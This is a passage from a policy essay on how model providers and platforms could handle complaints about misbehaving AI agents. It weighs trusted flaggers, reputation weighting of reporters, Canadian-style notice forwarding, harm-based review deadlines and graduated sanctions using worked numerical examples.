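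Suppose a flagger screens complaints about agents and passes on 90% of the valid ones and 10% of the others. The provider then gets 3,400 reports, of which 79% are valid. After its own review, it stops 2,430 violators and 105 innocent agents, so 4% of its stops are wrong, compared with 28% without the flagger. If it trusts the flagger and skips its own review, it stops 2,700 violators and 700 innocent agents, so 21% of its stops are wrong. Most of the improvement therefore depends on the provider also reviewing the reports that the flagger passes on.

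There was a similar contrast at YouTube in late 2023, when its reviewers judged about 13% of copyright requests made through the public form abusive or invalid, but only 1.3% of those made through a form reserved for approved companies.

A priority lane for trusted flaggers does little if most complaints still arrive by the ordinary route. The reports that Trujillo and colleagues compared list 3,487 actions after notices from trusted flaggers in the second half of 2025, against about 1.15 million after notices from everyone else. Even allowing for the inconsistencies they found, trusted flaggers' notices account for a tiny share. Getting from 28% to 4% would require the public to send its complaints to the flaggers, as people do with REspect! im Netz.

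Someone then has to read all 10,000 reports, which at an hour each would take about 77 people working full time. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed people at seven trusted flaggers and found that becoming one brought more work but no extra money. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Meta accepted only 20 web addresses per report, and another platform accepted ten. REspect! im Netz gets 90% of its budget from public funds. There would probably be no trusted flagger for causes that nobody funds.

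The woman with the fourteen messages might turn to a consumer group. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations' *Trusted flagger* (2026) describes the federation's first months in that role, from June to December 2025. Platforms deleted about half of what the federation reported, and some replied late or not at all.

A vetted report also leads to more removals than an ordinary one. Debunk.org's *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026) says that 1,468 reports to Meta led to the removal of 26,255 Facebook pages and about 5.9 million advertisements, mostly for fraud, illegal gambling and similar schemes. That is about 18 pages and 4,000 advertisements per report. This is excellent when the target is a fraud network, but a mistaken report could cause just as many wrongful removals. Facebook listed only 1,116 actions after trusted flaggers' notices in the second half of 2025,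 so it probably counted most of these removals as its own initiative. An auditor who looked only at the trusted-flagger category would miss them.

Official pressure is the new abuse to worry about. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, monitor social media and apply to become a trusted flagger. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order removals or to demand information about users. Jahangir reports that 28 rights groups want the Commission to withdraw the plan because they believe platforms would treat the agency's notices as orders. The Commission's own draft guidelines recommend that bodies that can order removals not be trusted flaggers. The Commission says the proposal respects the difference between a notice and an order.

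According to heise's *Digital Services Act*, critics in Germany have called trusted flaggers an "opinion police", and two activists from HateAid, a trusted flagger, have faced US sanctions. Governments would also be tempted to misuse privileged reporting against AI agents. For example, an agency might use a privileged channel to the model provider to quietly stop an agent that files thousands of public records requests.

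### Weighting reports by past accuracy

A provider can instead let anyone report and give less weight to reports from people who have been wrong before. This barely changes the ordinary 30% case, because most people there report once and have no record, but it matters when someone files thousands of false reports.

Suppose the competitor files its 5,000 reports from 100 accounts, and the provider ignores an account after rejecting three of its reports. Reviewers would check about 3.5 reports from each account and wrongly accept 15% of them. The attack would then stop about 53 innocent agents instead of 750, and the wrongful share would fall from 40% to 29%. But the rule has no effect if the competitor files one report from each of 5,000 accounts. At a dollar per account, the full attack would cost $5,050 instead of $50, or about $7 for each agent stopped, which a competitor might still find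 cheap.

Reviewers' mistakes hurt honest reporters. Reviewers with a 90% catch rate reject one true report in ten, so a consumer group that was always right would lose its influence after about 30 reports. A more forgiving rule would also help dishonest reporters. Ye and Steinhardt tried a version of their reputation system in which the first false report counted no more than a true one, and it was not the best version in any setting.

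The rule also creates a market for accounts with good records. A person could build up an account's record by filing easy, true reports about obvious spam agents, then sell the account to someone who wants a rival removed. A provider could make such accounts less useful by keeping a separate record for each type of complaint, so that accurate spam reports would add no weight in a dispute about harassment.

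### Forwarding the complaint to the operator

Canada handles copyright complaints against internet subscribers without removing anything. Under its notice-and-notice system, which took effect in January 2015, the provider must pass the complaint on to the accused subscriber (Mondaq, *Canada's notice-and-notice copyright regime in force*). The provider does not tell the complainant who the subscriber is, but it keeps records for six months, or for a year if a court case begins; it can be liable for damages of $5,000 to $10,000 (Geist 2014).

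Some evidence suggests that a warning is enough for many people. Geist cites a 2010 figure that 71% of recipients did not infringe again. At the internet provider Rogers, 5% of subscribers had received a notice by 2011, and 68% of those had received only one. But neither figure has a comparison group, and someone who gets no further notice may have avoided detection. The lawyer Barry Sookman says in *Rethinking notice and notice after C-32* (2011) that internet providers had forwarded notices for almost ten years and still gave a parliamentary committee no study showing that this worked.

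Forwarding all 10,000 reports about agents would cause no wrongful stops, and no rightful ones either. A provider could then review only the agents that people report again. Suppose that:

- half of the 3,000 operators at fault fix the problem after the warning;
- half of the remaining 1,500 violators attract another report;
- one in ten of the 7,000 innocent agents does too.

The provider now reviews 1,450 reports instead of 10,000. It stops 675 violators and 105 innocent agents, so 13% of its stops are wrong. Counting the 1,500 operators who fixed the problem themselves, it has dealt with 2,175 violators, compared with 2,700 when it reviewed everything. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the harms are small but not if they are large, because every victim has to wait for a warning to fail before the provider stops the agent.

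The weakest assumption is that half of the operators would act. A household that gets a copyright warning has little to lose by stopping, whereas the subscription business earns money from the messages that keep customers from cancelling. The business could tell the retention agent to leave the woman who complained alone and carry on with everyone else. She would have no reason to report it again, and the provider would count the case as a success. To prevent this, the provider could check a few of the agent's other conversations some weeks after the warning.

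Forwarding also gives a stranger a way to reach the operator. Canadian copyright owners used the notices to demand money from subscribers, so Canada banned settlement offers and payment demands in them in December 2018. TorrentFreak's *Canada's new anti-abuse copyright notice rules are being ignored* (2019) found that such demands continued. One internet provider, Eastlink, told TorrentFreak that it received too many notices to filter out the demands. Mondaq's *Canadian copyright mid-year update* says it was unclear whether anyone could be punished for breaking the ban.

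An extortionist could use a forwarded complaint to demand money from an operator for not reporting the agent again. A form with fixed fields and no room for a message would make that harder. If the competitor filed its 5,000 false reports twice, the provider would review all of them and stop 750 more innocent agents, making 56% of its stops wrong. Because forwarding works against mistakes but not determined liars, the provider would also need to track reporters' accuracy.

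### A deadline that depends on the harm

The example so far has assumed that the provider has time to review every report. But the 40 reviewers described earlier can decide only 240 reports a day, or 7,200 a month, which leaves 2,800 of the month's 10,000 unreviewed. What happens to those 2,800 depends on the rule for reports that are still unreviewed at the deadline.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 reports allege severe harm, such as emptied bank accounts, deleted files or threats, and that 30% of these are valid, the same share as for the other reports. The provider could stop every agent whose report it has not read in time, or leave all those agents running. It could also give severe reports a short deadline, read them first, and leave an agent running if nobody reads an ordinary report about it in time.

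| Rule | Innocent agents stopped | All violators left running | Severe violators left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop agents with unread reports | 2,716 | 216 | 22 |
| Leave them running | 756 | 1,056 | 106 |
| Read severe reports first, then leave the rest running | 756 | 1,056 | 30 |

Reading the severe reports first gives nearly all of the protection of the strictest rule without its extra 1,960 wrongful stops, and it needs no more reviewers. But people with ordinary complaints, like the woman with the fourteen messages, may wait a long time for an answer or never get one.

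Existing laws vary their deadlines, though not always by harm. NetzDG's deadlines depended on how easy a post was to judge. California's law on AI incidents gives developers less time when lives are at risk, which is closer to what agents need.

If complainants choose the category, they will learn to mark their reports severe. Reviewers would first read the competitor's 5,000 false reports, all marked severe, along with the 1,000 genuine severe ones, and would then have time for only 1,200 of the 9,000 ordinary complaints. The provider should therefore choose the category, using facts it can check quickly. For example, an agent without access to payments cannot have emptied a bank account. The certificates that Chan and colleagues propose for agent IDs could support such a check before anyone reads the conversation.

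### Smaller steps before removal

The rules above change how many innocent agents the provider stops, while graduated measures change the cost of each mistake. The table applies different measures to the 1,050 innocent agents in the 30% case. It uses the invented figures from earlier, $20 for each hour an innocent agent is stopped and $20,000 for permanent removal, and assumes that each temporary measure lasts 48 hours.

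| Measure | Total cost to innocent operators | What a real violator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Block the agent from contacting the person who complained | Almost nothing | Mistreat its other 199 users |
| Disable a tool that does a fifth of its work | $0.2 million | Misuse its other tools |
| Halve its speed | $0.5 million | The same harm, more slowly |
| Pause it | $1.0 million | Nothing for two days |
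| Remove it permanently | $21 million | Nothing, unless the operator sets it up again |

The provider could apply the first measure as soon as a complaint arrives, because it does little harm if the complaint is false. Disabling the retention agent's tool for sending unprompted messages would end the harassment and let refunds continue. Slowing an agent helps when the harm comes from volume, as with spam, but hardly helps when a single action can delete a database.

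The steps available depend on who receives the complaint. A platform can withdraw a permission or limit how many messages an agent sends there. A model provider can slow or refuse calls to its model, but the agent's tools are usually in the operator's software. Chan and colleagues propose *oversight layers*, which let a person step in and change or block an agent's actions, and *rollbacks*, which undo them. They point out that both, unlike agent IDs, are useful even if few firms adopt them. A rollback would also make a delay less harmful, because the provider could reverse a wrong purchase after the review, though it could not unsend a message.

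A pause also leaves time for a second review. Suppose the provider pauses all 3,750 agents that fail the original review, and different reviewers with the same accuracy check them within 48 hours. If their errors are independent, the provider permanently removes 2,430 violators and 158 innocent agents, so 6% of removals are wrong. Reviewers who read the same incomplete logs would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real share would be higher.

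At $40 an hour, the extra reviews would cost the provider $150,000 and save innocent operators about $17 million. The provider gets none of that saving, so it has little reason to pay for the reviews unless a law or contract requires it. The reviews would also release 270 real violators. If each did $200 of damage an hour, as in the earlier example, the losses would reach about $17 million in 13 days. For severe harm, the second reviewers should therefore release an agent only on good evidence that it is innocent.

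Small enforcement steps can also be abused because they require less proof. If every report triggered an automatic 48-hour pause, the competitor's $50 worth of false reports would cost its rivals $4.8 million. Someone who filed one false report a week against the same agent could keep it paused more than a quarter of the time without persuading a reviewer. A provider can limit this by making only the narrowest block automatic and requiring a review before any pause. It can also refuse to pause an agent again over conduct the provider has already cleared.
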